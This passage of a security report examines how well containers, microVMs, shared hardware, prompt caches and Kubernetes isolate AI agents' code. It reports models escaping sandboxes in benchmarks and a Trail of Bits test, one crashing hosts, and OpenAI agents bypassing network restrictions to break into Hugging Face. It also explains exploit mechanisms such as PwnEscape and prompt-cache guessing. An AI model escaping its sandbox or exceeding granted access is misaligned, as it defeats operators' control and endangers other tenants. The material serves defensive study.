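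The model gets a command line inside a container, usually with administrator rights there, and must read a file on the host. It is told that it is in a container and should escape, but not which weakness is present. The "host" is itself a virtual machine, so a successful escape does no harm. Nobody monitors the model or tries to stop it.

An expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need to complete them, and two others checked the ratings. Tasks at levels 1 and 2 should take less than half an hour. In the original test, each model attempted each task five times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) per attempt.

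The largest models escaped reliably at levels 1 and 2. These levels include containers in Docker's privileged mode, which Daytona uses. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40 per cent of runs, with an error range of 26 to 56 per cent. No model succeeded at level 4 or 5.

Many runs cost only about $1, so an attacker could afford to try repeatedly. The success rate also rose with the token limit, by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the limit doubled.

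GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27 per cent of runs, compared with 50 per cent for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened GPT-5.2's ability to work as an agent. Their transcripts also support a simpler explanation, that the low score partly reflects refusals rather than a lack of skill. GPT-5.2 gave up early in 92 per cent of its failed runs, and language resembling a refusal appeared in about 46 per cent of all its runs. An attacker could get around this by choosing a model that doesn't refuse.

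The original results were out of date within about two months. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, escaped at least once in every task, including those at levels 4 and 5, so the public set could no longer measure further improvement. The researchers keep a separate private set.

The newer models had a limit of 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original, so some of the improvement may come from the higher limit. The table shows how often the newer models failed. The last column is calculated assuming each model completed all 90 runs, five per task.

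| Model | Failed runs | Failures in which the sandbox stopped responding | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 | 64% |

In every failed Mythos Preview run, the model broke its own sandbox while trying to escape. The researchers count these crashes as failures because, in a real deployment, a crash would attract attention and end the agent's access. But some attempts crashed the virtual machine that stood in for the host. On a real shared host, such a crash would interrupt other customers' work.

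The benchmark measures what happens when an operator leaves a container misconfigured or unpatched. It doesn't test whether a model can find new flaws in a well-maintained system, and it excludes hypervisors. The models did find four routes that the researchers hadn't planned, some of which relied on default login details in the surrounding virtual machine. OpenAI had seen similar behaviour in 2024, when its o1 model found a misconfigured Docker interface during a security test and used it to read protected files.

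### A model against a virtual machine

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, from the security company Trail of Bits, describes an August 2026 test of an ordinary virtual machine. A tester at the company gave OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber a guest running on QEMU and KVM and told it to break out and read a file on the host. The tester counted three escapes, which vary considerably in strength as evidence.

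The first attempt used Januscape, which the tester's machine had not yet patched. The model wrote its own attack program, but after about an hour the program crashed the host instead of reaching the file. This result is better described as a crash than an escape, and the public demonstration that Arnold describes could already crash a host. The tester had no doubt that the model would have succeeded after more revision.

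The tester then installed the latest kernel available for Debian 12, an older version of Linux that still receives security updates. This time the model escaped through libslirp, a library that gives virtual machines network access. The tester hadn't known what libslirp was. The model combined a published flaw, still present in the version Debian 12 shipped, with another that libslirp's developers had fixed without labelling it as a security problem.

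For the third attempt, the tester built the newest versions of QEMU and libslirp, leaving out features the guest didn't need. The model worked for about 12 hours with little human help beyond restarting the machine when it froze. It escaped by combining four flaws in QEMU, KVM and libslirp. Three were zero-days, meaning no fix existed when the model found them. Linux developers had already fixed the fourth, but Debian hadn't included the fix because nobody had recognised the flaw as a security issue.

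The third result is the strongest of the three because it includes new flaws in current software, but the test still differed from an attack by a cloud customer. The tester started the agent on the host, with remote access to the guest, so that a crash in the guest would not end the test. From there, the agent could learn things about the host that a customer could not. The tester relied on checking the final attack for cheating.

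The tester had also switched off the host's protections against processor flaws. The model detected this and tried to read the host's memory through the hardware, but the method proved too unreliable. The final attack used four flaws, none of them in hardware, so the missing protections probably didn't decide the outcome. The test also used a single development machine, and a careful cloud provider would run a newer and more restricted system.

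The model also attacked Firecracker. It froze the machine through several Linux kernel flaws, all of which already had fixes, but it did not escape. Trail of Bits considers Firecracker a much harder target but accepts that the model might have succeeded with more time. The test therefore gives good reason to doubt an ordinary QEMU virtual machine and only limited reassurance about Firecracker.

### The Vercel Sandbox challenge

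From 18 August to 1 September 2026, Vercel invited researchers to break the isolation of Vercel Sandbox, its microVM service, offering up to $50,000 per report and up to $1 million in total. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had bypassed the network restrictions on their test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Vercel Sandbox runs each customer's code in a container inside a Firecracker microVM, on physical servers that Vercel rents from AWS. Vercel treats the microVM, not the container, as the security boundary, so its challenge to researchers didn't count escapes from the container into the guest. Researchers also had to demonstrate their attacks on a live sandbox. Before the challenge, Vercel's chief technology officer had an AI model without safeguards attack the product. The model mapped the guest kernel and wrote a program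 to search for flaws, but it did not escape.

The challenge produced one finding rated Critical, a flaw in the Linux kernel that its discoverers called PwnEscape. According to Yibelo's *PwnEscape*, researchers at the security firm pwn.ai found it within three days. People chose the questions and directed the work, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reasoning about the kernel's source code. The discovery is therefore stronger evidence of what experts can do with a model's help than of what a model could do alone. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) relays a report that Vercel paid the maximum bounty of $50,000.

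Despite that headline, the flaw was in the host code that handles network traffic, not in KVM. When a guest sends a packet, the host's kernel checks the header and passes the packet on. The kernel may also have to finish the packet's checksum, a number that helps the receiver detect errors, using information the guest supplied. This step could change the header after the kernel had checked it. The kernel then used the altered header without checking it again, and could send out some of the host's memory with the packet.

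The researchers demonstrated this leak on Vercel's production servers, and Vercel confirmed it. Each packet could carry about 32 bytes of host memory, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), and a guest could keep reading memory for as long as it sent packets. Vercel said none of the submitted reports showed access to customers' files, secrets or application data. The Hacker News found no sign that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

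Although 32 bytes is a small amount, the leak could add up quickly. One gibibyte (GiB) is 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, bytes:

- 1,073,741,824 ÷ 32 = 33,554,432 packets, or about 33.6 million
- 33,554,432 ÷ 10,000 packets a second ≈ 3,355 seconds, or about 56 minutes

The rate of 10,000 packets a second is an assumption, not a measurement from Vercel's servers. The calculation also assumes that every packet returns different bytes, and repeated data would slow the process. But an attacker might not need a whole gibibyte. A 256-bit encryption key is 32 bytes long, so with luck a single packet could contain one, though the attacker would have to recognise it to use it.

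The researchers went further only in their own laboratory, on machines set up to match Vercel's. There, two packets were enough to crash a host and every sandbox on it. They also used the flaw to gain administrator control of a host. In November, Yibelo's *Firecracker VM Escape* described a complete takeover on a Firecracker system in which the microVM kept running normally afterwards, so the operator could not have relied on a crash as a warning.

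The similarity between the two systems makes a takeover of a Vercel production host plausible, but nobody demonstrated one. Yibelo stressed that the result was not a claim about any vendor's production environment. The researchers found no misconfiguration in Vercel's servers, and Yibelo describes the product as better protected than the industry standard.

### Why a sound virtual machine monitor did not help

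PwnEscape didn't depend on an error in Firecracker. A microVM's own kernel handles its system calls, but Firecracker passes each network packet to the host's kernel, whose networking code then processes data that the guest controls. A fault in that code can expose the host even if Firecracker works as intended.

Firecracker's system-call filter couldn't prevent this either, because any sandbox with a network connection needs permission to send packets, and the danger was in the contents of a permitted request. gVisor's developers had made a related point about disk reads.

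Comparisons of code size can therefore mislead. A packet from the guest also passes through host networking code that Firecracker's line count leaves out. Both successful QEMU escapes in the Trail of Bits test also used networking code, in libslirp. The risk extended well beyond Vercel. In its report on the challenge, quoted by The Hacker News, the company said that almost every large cloud relies on the same layer of the Linux kernel to separate customers.

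### What a microVM still buys

MicroVMs still block many attacks that would work against containers. An attacker in a microVM who used Copy Fail, Fragnesia or the networking flaw that AlmaLinux reported in June would compromise only the guest's kernel and would need a second flaw to reach the host. AlmaLinux's four rebuilds in two weeks show how often an operator might depend on that extra barrier.

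In tests, microVMs made escapes harder and more expensive. SandboxEscapeBench found that models could escape from badly configured containers for about a dollar. GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped from QEMU but not from Firecracker, which runs microVMs, and a two-week challenge with a $1 million prize pool produced a single Critical report against Firecracker sandboxes. Each test covered only certain attackers and a limited period, so these results don't prove that the next model will fail.

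A microVM can't stop data from leaving through a connection that the host allows. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes a separate flaw in Vercel's firewall that let an agent send data to unapproved destinations without leaving its microVM.

### Patching the host

Quick patching removes known flaws before most attackers can use them. AlmaLinux 9 had an official fix for Januscape three days after its public disclosure. Lukoshko explains that AlmaLinux released its patched kernels without waiting for Red Hat, whose version of Linux it normally follows. Customers of a hosted service can't install such a fix themselves because, as Arnold points out, it has to go into the kernel of the machine that runs the virtual machines.

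The period before disclosure is harder to manage because operators who receive no warning have no reason to act. Blanco (2026) reports in *PwnEscape* that Linux developers added the fix to the main kernel on 14 October, one day before the researchers published the flaw. AlmaLinux offered test versions on 16 October. The Vercel challenge had ended on 1 September, so at least six weeks probably passed between the discovery and the fix. Yibelo writes that Vercel moved quickly during this period to protect its own customers and warned other affected providers.

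The fix is partial. It adds a check at five places in the networking code, and its author describes it as an extra layer of defence that does not replace fuller checks on packets as they enter the kernel. Organisations disagreed about how urgent the flaw was. The kernel's maintainers rated it 9.3 out of 10 and Red Hat rated it 8.8, but Ubuntu listed it as medium. An operator who quickly patches only the highest-rated flaws might have acted at once or waited, depending on which rating they read.

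AI models make slow patching more dangerous. Linux developers publish the source code of a fix before many distributions deliver it to users, and a capable model can work out the flaw from the change. In all three Trail of Bits attempts, the model used at least one flaw that developers had already fixed. Even the attack with three zero-days relied on an older KVM flaw that Debian hadn't patched. A timely update would have broken that attack, though the model might have found another.

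### Short lifetimes and dedicated hosts

Trail of Bits recommends limiting how long agents can run and giving each task a fresh environment. A time limit would reduce how much data a slow leak like PwnEscape's could expose. At the assumed 10,000 packets a second, a guest could extract about 288 MB in 15 minutes, compared with about 9.2 GB in eight hours. A limit would also give a model less time to search for flaws from inside the sandbox. GPT 5.6-Cyber worked for about 12 hours on its longest attack.

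But attackers can develop an attack elsewhere before they open a sandbox. The PwnEscape researchers built machines that matched Vercel's and developed the takeover there. An attacker who did the same could open a short-lived sandbox and run the finished attack within minutes. An attacker might also open one sandbox after another to keep leaking data, so a provider needs to watch for unusual activity both within and across a customer's sessions.

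Short sessions also make patching easier. A kernel update normally requires a restart, and the provider must first move or end the work on that machine. If every session ends within eight hours, the provider can stop sending new work to a host and restart it the same day. With sessions of up to 14 days, as in the newer AgentCore option, the provider must either interrupt customers or leave the host unpatched for longer.

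A dedicated host limits the damage differently, by giving the retailer's sandbox a physical server to itself. A malicious customer can't then attack the retailer by escaping from a neighbouring sandbox on the same server, and if the retailer's own agent escapes, the host's memory should contain no other customer's work. The retailer would pay for a whole server to run a sandbox that needs one CPU and 5 GiB of memory, so this arrangement makes most sense for sensitive data or for agents that run all day. The provider would also have to clear the server before giving it to another customer, and keep its own administrative credentials off the machine, since an attacker who controls one host could use them to reach other hosts.

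## What can leak through shared processors, GPUs and model caches?

Shared hardware can expose one customer's data to another even when every sandbox works as designed. In the best-documented case, researchers copied a web server's private key out of a neighbouring virtual machine on Google Cloud in about 14 hours on average. The cheaper modes for sharing graphics processors (GPUs) separate customers poorly. Several commercial model services also shared caches between users, which could reveal whether another user had sent a particular prompt.

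A side channel lets an attacker infer a victim's data from effects such as timing, without reading the data directly. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* gives the example of a program that checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. A guess with the right first character takes slightly longer to fail, so an attacker who can measure the time precisely can work out the password character by character.

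### Speculative execution

A processor keeps recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories close to each core. Reading from a cache is much faster than reading from main memory, so a program can time a read to learn whether the data was already in the cache.

Processors also run instructions before it is clear whether the program will need them. At a branch, where a program could continue in more than one way, the processor's branch predictor predicts the path from past behaviour. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched stays in the cache.

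Spectre, a family of attacks that researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits those leftovers. Programs that use the same core may share its branch predictor. An attacker can train the predictor so that a victim program briefly fetches a secret and leaves a trace in the cache that depends on the secret's value. The attacker then reads the trace by timing memory accesses.

### VMScape

Chip makers responded to Spectre by stopping guests from influencing the host's predictions. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich found that a guest could still influence predictions in the virtual machine monitor, which runs on the host as an ordinary program. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* reports that their attack read the memory of QEMU, a virtual machine monitor, at 32 bytes per second on an AMD Zen 4 processor. It found and copied a disk-encryption key within about 18 minutes. Copying a 32-byte key takes one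 second at that rate, so finding the key must have taken most of the time.

QEMU normally runs as a separate process for each virtual machine, so VMScape exposes what the host holds for the attacker's own machine and doesn't directly expose a neighbour's memory. The attack matters most to providers that keep credentials in the virtual machine monitor to hide them from an agent.

*VMSCAPE*, the Linux kernel's guide to the flaw, lists AMD's Zen processors, related Hygon chips and several Intel generations, including Alder Lake and newer, as affected. Linux now clears the branch predictor after a guest has run and before the virtual machine monitor takes over. It skips this step if the host's kernel can handle the guest's request alone. Processors with simultaneous multithreading (SMT), in which one core runs two threads at once, may need a further setting for complete protection.

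The slowdown from the fix depends on how often a guest needs the virtual machine monitor. *VMSCAPE optimization for BHI variant* (Gupta, 2025) measured network transfers between a guest and its host on a recent Intel server chip. The fix reduced throughput by up to 12.5 per cent for guests with one virtual processor and by up to 3.7 per cent for guests with four. A narrower fix, which suits newer Intel chips, reduced throughput by at most 3.8 per cent in any test. A script that mostly calculates should slow down less than these network tests did.

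### The return of L1TF

L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), another flaw from January 2018, briefly bypasses the second set of page tables that confines a guest to its own memory. When a guest's page-table entry is invalid, an affected Intel processor stops translating the address. But it may still speculatively use data in the core's level 1 (L1) cache from the corresponding physical address, even if that data belongs to someone else.

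Turning off the second set of page tables would stop the leak, but cloud providers consider the slowdown too great. Instead, they empty the L1 cache before a guest runs, at least after the host has done riskier work, and use core scheduling to stop two customers from running on the same core at the same time. The hypervisor can still run on one thread of a core while a guest runs on the other. Linux developers knew about this gap but doubted that anyone could exploit it.

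*Rain* (Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues) showed that a guest virtual machine can read host memory by combining speculative execution in KVM, the hypervisor, with a processor flaw called L1TF. KVM contains code that checks whether a number supplied by the guest is within the bounds of a list. During speculation, the processor may read beyond the list before the check finishes, which brings other host memory into the L1 cache. The code is harmless alone because it doesn't reveal what was read, but the guest can use L1TF to read that data from the cache. This makes KVM a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it.

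On Google Cloud, the attack recovered a web server's complete private key in 25 of 28 runs. Successful runs took 14.2 hours on average. The opening search could take from half an hour to three days, while copying the key took about 24 minutes. The attack read about one byte per second, and about half the bytes were wrong on a single reading, partly because of a defence that Google hasn't described publicly. The researchers overcame this by checking their results as they went.

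The same attack on AWS detected two other virtual machines on the host but leaked none of their data. AWS leaves customers' memory out of the hypervisor's address space, so an attacker can't make the hypervisor fetch it. Saidi, in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, says guest data on AWS's current virtualisation system was not at risk.

Four of AWS's ten Intel-based general-purpose machine types may use affected processors, as may four of Google's 20. Neither company publishes how many such machines it runs. Both installed a Linux patch that removes the faulty code pattern from the place the researchers exploited. Google also deployed address space isolation, which keeps sensitive memory inaccessible to the hypervisor until needed. It paid the researchers more than $150,000.

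### Do these attacks work on a busy cloud?

The attack by Hertogh and colleagues succeeded in all ten runs while three extra virtual machines put heavy pressure on the host's caches, disk and network. Such activity can obscure a side channel by constantly replacing the contents of the caches, but the runs took 15.2 hours on average, which was not significantly slower than on a mostly idle host. The monitoring systems at AWS and Google didn't detect any of the attacks over several months.

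The researchers rented whole hosts from AWS's and Google's production fleets, so no other customer's data was at risk. Both companies confirmed that their shared hosts use the same hardware and software. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the attack works under noise, but it didn't test whether an attacker could get onto the same machine as a chosen victim. VUSec, the research group behind the attack, acknowledges that the attacker must share a processor with the victim.

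Hosted agent tools make the attack harder still. The attackers controlled their own virtual machine and installed a modified kernel in it, but a code interpreter's customer may have to take over the guest kernel first. The retailer's sandbox might also disappear before the attack finishes. A tool server or gateway that runs for weeks and holds many customers' credentials would be a better target.

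Noise mattered more in an attack on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs many customers' scripts as V8 isolates within one process. The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located Worker at 12 Bits/Second* (2026) describes how researchers extracted a login token they had placed in a second script of their own. They ran the test on production servers at night, when the processors were 10 to 25 per cent busy. Higher load slowed the leak but didn't stop it.

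The peak rate of 12 bits per second was 360 times that of a similar attack in 2021. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit key takes about 21 seconds, compared with just over two hours at the earlier rate. Cloudflare had tried to detect suspicious scripts and move them into separate processes, but only after a script finished a task. The researchers kept one task running for hours, and their network activity also hid the signal that the detector used.

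Cloudflare called this a limitation of its implementation, while the researchers blamed the detection method itself. The researchers' explanation is more convincing because the attacker could control both the timing and the signal that detection depended on. Cloudflare has since improved detection and added memory protection inside each process. It found no sign that anyone had used the attack in the previous three years.

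Researchers keep finding ways around individual Spectre fixes. Bada (2026), in *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET*, describes an MIT attack that exploited the brief interval between clearing a processor's state and using it. The attack read a Linux password file in 18 minutes. Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, reports an attack on the compilers that browsers and language runtimes use to speed up scripts, so it is relevant to hosted browsers and isolates.

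A chip maker can also change its list of safe processors. AMD first said its Zen 5 chips were not vulnerable to two flaws it disclosed in 2025, then reversed that position. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) says Google has blocked attacks between virtual machines on these chips, but customers must still patch the guest operating systems. They must also fully stop and start the virtual machine, because restarting only its operating system isn't enough. A company that runs several clients' sandboxes inside one rented virtual machine would depend on that step.

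Encrypting a virtual machine's memory doesn't remove these channels either, since *SKYFALL* recovered data from AMD's protected virtual machines through the processor's cache.

### Four ways to share a GPU

Language models usually run on GPUs, and some tools also use GPUs for data analysis or image processing. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs support several configurations, which differ in how much of the hardware customers share.

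| Arrangement | What each workload gets | What workloads still share |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Its own address space and a turn on the processor | Physical memory, caches and the effects of some faults |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Its own address space on chips since 2017, while running alongside other workloads | Physical memory, caches and some faults, which can end every workload on the GPU |
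| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Its own compute units, memory and portion of the main cache | The chip, its connection to the host and some internal circuits |
| Whole GPU | The entire chip while the customer has it | The surrounding host and, if the provider doesn't clear it, leftover data |

Separate address spaces stop programs from directly accessing each other's memory, but the programs can still compete for the same caches, and physical faults can still occur in neighbouring memory cells. Time-slicing and MPS therefore suit jobs whose owners trust each other, such as jobs from the same company.

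MIG gives stronger isolation because it divides the hardware itself, into as many as seven partitions on some chips. However, *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang et al., 2023) found that partitions still shared an address-translation cache, which two cooperating programs could use to send signals between partitions. This is weaker than stealing data from an unwilling victim, but it shows that MIG doesn't remove every side channel.

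Giving each customer a whole GPU avoids simultaneous sharing, but the provider must clear the chip between customers. In 2024, Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read data another had left in a GPU's local memory. Its researchers used the flaw to reconstruct a language model's replies on an AMD chip. The flaw also affected some Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination chips, but the researchers did not find it on the NVIDIA chips they tested.

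### Rowhammer on GPUs

A Rowhammer attack can change data in memory that the attacker has no permission to write to. Repeatedly accessing one row of memory cells can disturb the charge in nearby rows and flip stored bits. Rowhammer had long affected ordinary computer memory before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on an NVIDIA GPU.

Researchers produced eight bit flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation and server card. A single flip in a stored image-recognition model reduced its accuracy from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The researchers assumed that the attacker and victim took turns using the same GPU, and the attacker had to control carefully where the victim's data sat in memory. The attack corrupted the victim's model but didn't reveal its contents.

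NVIDIA recommends error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra data so the memory can repair a flipped bit. Lin and colleagues found that enabling ECC on the A6000 slowed machine-learning work by up to 10 per cent and used about 6 per cent of the memory. They found no flips on the A100, a data-centre chip with a different type of memory, so their results can't be generalised to all cloud GPUs.

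The 2026 successors were more serious because they targeted page tables. *GPUBreach* used bit flips to give an ordinary GPU program access to other programs' GPU memory. It then combined this access with flaws in NVIDIA's driver to gain administrator control of the host. Two related attacks, *GDDRHammer* and *GeForge*, also reached the host's memory, but only with the IOMMU off, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can access.

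### The NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw

Partitioning a GPU doesn't protect the software that connects it to a container. In July 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a critical flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which many cloud services use to give containers access to GPUs. The toolkit ran a setup program with administrator rights on the host, and settings in a customer's container image could make that program load the customer's code.

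A flaw in NVIDIA's container toolkit could let a malicious customer take over the host and reach other customers' models and data. Much like the runc flaws disclosed later that year, it was most dangerous for services that let customers supply their own images. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8. Wiz estimated that 37 per cent of cloud environments had vulnerable software, but this figure doesn't show how many accepted images from outside customers.

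A virtual machine around each customer's containers would have contained this attack, even with the same faulty toolkit inside. MIG alone would not have, because the faulty program ran on the host's CPU.

### Why a repeated prompt gets a faster reply

For each token in a prompt, every layer of a language model calculates two sets of numbers, called a key and a value, which that layer uses when processing later tokens. The server stores these numbers in a key-value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token of the reply.

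A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts start with the same 5,000 tokens, the server can compute the keys and values for those tokens once and reuse them. Agents benefit greatly from this because they resend the same instructions and tool descriptions at each step.

Reuse also creates a side channel, because a fast reply suggests that someone recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. If customers share the cache, an attacker can guess part of the retailer's prompt and time the reply to test the guess. The server never returns the retailer's text, so this differs from an application cache that sends a customer the wrong record.

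### PromptPeek

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptPeek, an attack that used this signal. It targeted SGLang, open-source software for running language models, which could serve requests with the longest cached prefix first. The researchers sent groups of guesses and watched the order of the replies instead of relying on small timing differences. Another language model suggested likely next tokens, which kept the number of guesses manageable.

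Suppose the attacker wants to recover 20 tokens from the retailer's prompt and has 50 candidates for each. Guessing the whole sequence at once could take 50²⁰ attempts, or about 9.5 × 10³³. But as in AWS's password example, the system lets the attacker confirm each token before guessing the next, so recovering all 20 takes at most 50 × 20 = 1,000 guesses. The average is about 510 if the correct token is equally likely to be anywhere in each list.

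This calculation assumes that the right token is always among the candidates, the signal is reliable and the retailer's prompt stays in the cache. Repeating a measurement doesn't easily remove noise, because the first measurement may have put the attacker's wrong guess in the cache.

The size of each reusable block also affects how many guesses an attacker needs. vLLM, another open-source serving program, normally reuses complete blocks of 16 tokens. An attacker who knows none of a block would need up to 50¹⁶ guesses, or about 1.5 × 10²⁷, to match it. If the prompt follows a standard form and only two tokens in the block are unknown, the maximum falls to 2,500. PromptPeek is therefore most worrying when the attacker already knows the prompt's structure.

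### An audit of commercial APIs

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether real services had this side channel. In late 2024, they used accounts they controlled to time how long each of 17 providers took to return the first token for prompts that should already be in the cache and for new ones.

If a service has no cache, the two sets of times should follow the same distribution. The researchers tested this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions:

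D = maxₜ |F₁(t) − F₂(t)|

Here, F₁(t) is the share of replies to previously sent prompts that started within time t, and F₂(t) is the same share for new prompts. If caching has no effect, a large D is unlikely. The researchers required a p-value below 10⁻⁸, so ordinary variation in network speed was very unlikely to produce a false detection. To find out who shared a cache, they sent the original prompt from one account and the repeat from another.

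The researchers detected caching at eight providers, and seven of these, including OpenAI, shared caches between users in different organisations. An attacker could have used the shared caches to test a specific guess, such as whether someone had recently submitted a particular document. The researchers didn't recover an unknown prompt from a real customer, or show that token-by-token extraction would have worked on every service.

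After the researchers reported their findings, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or explaining their cache policies. OpenAI now states in its documentation that it doesn't share prompt caches between organisations. In February 2026, Anthropic began separating caches on its own API by workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account, instead of by organisation.

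Organisation-level isolation may still not protect customers who share an account from each other. If a software company serves the retailer and its competitors through one OpenAI account, OpenAI treats them as a single organisation. The software company must then prevent its customers from learning about each other's prompts through side channels, including any cached-token counts it passes on to them.

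### What stronger separation costs

Giving each tenant a separate prompt cache is usually worthwhile. Each customer still gets faster replies when its own agent repeats a prefix, and the provider loses reuse only where different tenants send the same text. vLLM can keep the caches separate by including a secret value for each tenant in cache lookups.

That loss can be large for a popular agent with long, standard instructions. Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, needs about 320 KiB of KV cache per token at 16-bit precision, so a 5,000-token prefix takes about 1.6 GB. Separate copies for 100 tenants would need about 164 GB, more than the total memory of two 80 GB GPUs. A provider could share the cache for the public instructions and keep each tenant's cache separate after that point, as long as it can reliably tell where private text begins. Delaying replies to hide cache hits would still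 save computation, but customers would lose the faster response.

On processors, ordinary core scheduling is worth keeping because it blocks direct attacks between customers on the same core. It didn't stop L1TF Reloaded, and even helped the attack by placing the attacker's two virtual processors on the same core. A stricter form would pause the guest's other thread whenever the hypervisor runs, but Hertogh and colleagues describe its performance overhead as major. Making customers' memory inaccessible to the hypervisor adds much less overhead, and it protected customers' data on AWS.

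AWS says that its EC2 virtual machines never share a core at the same time. Some low-cost types take turns on a core, and AWS clears the processor's state between turns. These commitments apply to EC2 machines, so a customer of a hosted tool should ask whether they also apply between the much smaller microVMs that run agents' code.

A dedicated host also rules out processor attacks from neighbours, but it is expensive for one small sandbox. A dedicated GPU is even harder to justify for occasional work, so a MIG partition is a reasonable compromise for many customers. Neither a dedicated host nor a dedicated GPU protects the retailer's prompts if its agent calls a model service with a shared cache.

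## What does the orchestration layer expose?

The orchestrator can start, change and stop every tenant's workloads, so a flaw in it can expose many customers at once even if every sandbox and processor works as designed. In June 2025, researchers found a token on a build server that gave them control of more than 3,000 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers. Other flaws let code in an ordinary workload take over a whole cluster, the group of machines that one orchestrator manages.

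### From request to deletion

Suppose the retailer's code interpreter runs on Kubernetes. The tool service requests a sandbox from the API server, the entry point to the cluster's control plane. The API server checks that the tool service has permission. Programs called admission controllers then review the request and can change or reject it.

The scheduler chooses a node (a machine in the cluster) with enough free memory and processor time. A program on that node called the kubelet prepares a pod, the smallest unit Kubernetes runs, which holds one or more containers. The pod needs an image, a package with Python and the libraries the script uses. The node downloads the image from a store called a registry or reuses a copy it already has. Before the script runs, the kubelet also makes credentials available inside the pod, usually as files, and a network plug-in gives the pod an address.

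When the script finishes, the platform can keep the pod for the retailer's next request, reset it for reuse or delete it. Deleting the pod removes its temporary files, but storage volumes, logs and snapshots can remain, and a key for an outside service keeps working until it expires or someone revokes it.

### Namespaces, nodes and clusters

A Kubernetes namespace is a named group of records in the control plane. Administrators use it to control who can create or read those records and how many resources the group may use. It is unrelated to the Linux namespaces that limit what a container can see. Two pods in different Kubernetes namespaces can run on the same node, and if they use ordinary containers, they share its Linux kernel. An attacker who escapes from one pod can reach the other, whatever access rules the administrator has set.

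Namespaces don't separate network traffic either. Ye (2022) and Stakater's *Namespace-Based Multi-Tenancy* explain that any pod can contact any other by default. To prevent this, an administrator has to add network policies, which work only if the cluster's network plug-in enforces them.

Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* distinguishes isolation in the control plane from isolation on the nodes that run tenants' work. The table compares four common arrangements. Its last column assumes that the pods are ordinary containers.

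| Arrangement | What each tenant gets | What tenants still share | What an attacker can reach after escaping a container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namespace per tenant | Its own access rules, quota and network policies | The API server, the nodes and cluster-wide definitions | Every tenant with a pod on that node |
| Dedicated nodes | Its own nodes | The API server, the scheduler and often the physical hosts beneath the nodes | That tenant's node and any credentials on it |
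| Virtual cluster | Its own API server and cluster-wide definitions | The nodes and the host cluster's control plane | Every tenant with a pod on that node |
| Separate cluster | Its own control plane and nodes | The provider's management systems and often the physical hosts | That tenant's cluster |

A virtual cluster gives each tenant its own control plane, but Stakater's *Kubernetes Multi-Tenancy* explains that the workloads still run on the host cluster's nodes. Virtual clusters suit customers who manage their own applications through Kubernetes. The retailer's sales manager only wants a script to run, so a separate control plane adds little protection.

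Separate clusters provide "full isolation of the Kubernetes control plane", according to Kubernetes (2021). But a provider may use one management cluster to create all the others, and an attacker who took over that cluster could reach every tenant.

Stakater, which sells software for sharing clusters, argues that most platforms need only soft multitenancy, in which tenants broadly trust each other. That may be right for departments of one company, but it doesn't fit a service that runs model-written code for strangers. Such a service should at least combine namespaces with gVisor or virtual machines. Dedicated nodes would limit the damage if that barrier failed.

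### The Agent Sandbox project

An agent's workspace is usually a single long-lived container with its own files and identity. An operator could build one from three standard Kubernetes components, but Kubernetes (2026) warns that managing these for every agent would be "an operational nightmare". Agent Sandbox, an open-source project within Kubernetes, replaces them with one object called a Sandbox.

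In Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025), a SandboxTemplate specifies an environment's image, resource limits and initial security policies. A user or program can then request an environment through a SandboxClaim without specifying those details.

According to Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, the software relies on a separate runtime, such as gVisor or Kata Containers, to confine code, and selects that runtime through a Kubernetes setting called RuntimeClass. To use gVisor, for example, an administrator first installs it on the nodes and registers it under a name. The template includes that name in the pod's description, and the node starts the pod under gVisor.

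If the template specifies a runtime that the node doesn't have, the pod fails to start. If it specifies no runtime, Kubernetes uses the default, which is usually an ordinary container. A Sandbox object can therefore share the host's kernel with other tenants. The project's website describes the depth of isolation as "a deployment choice", so a customer needs to ask which RuntimeClass the provider uses.

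A tenant who can only submit claims has to accept the runtime set in the operator's template, but a tenant with permission to create pods directly could leave that runtime out, unless an admission controller rejects pods without it.

### Warm pools

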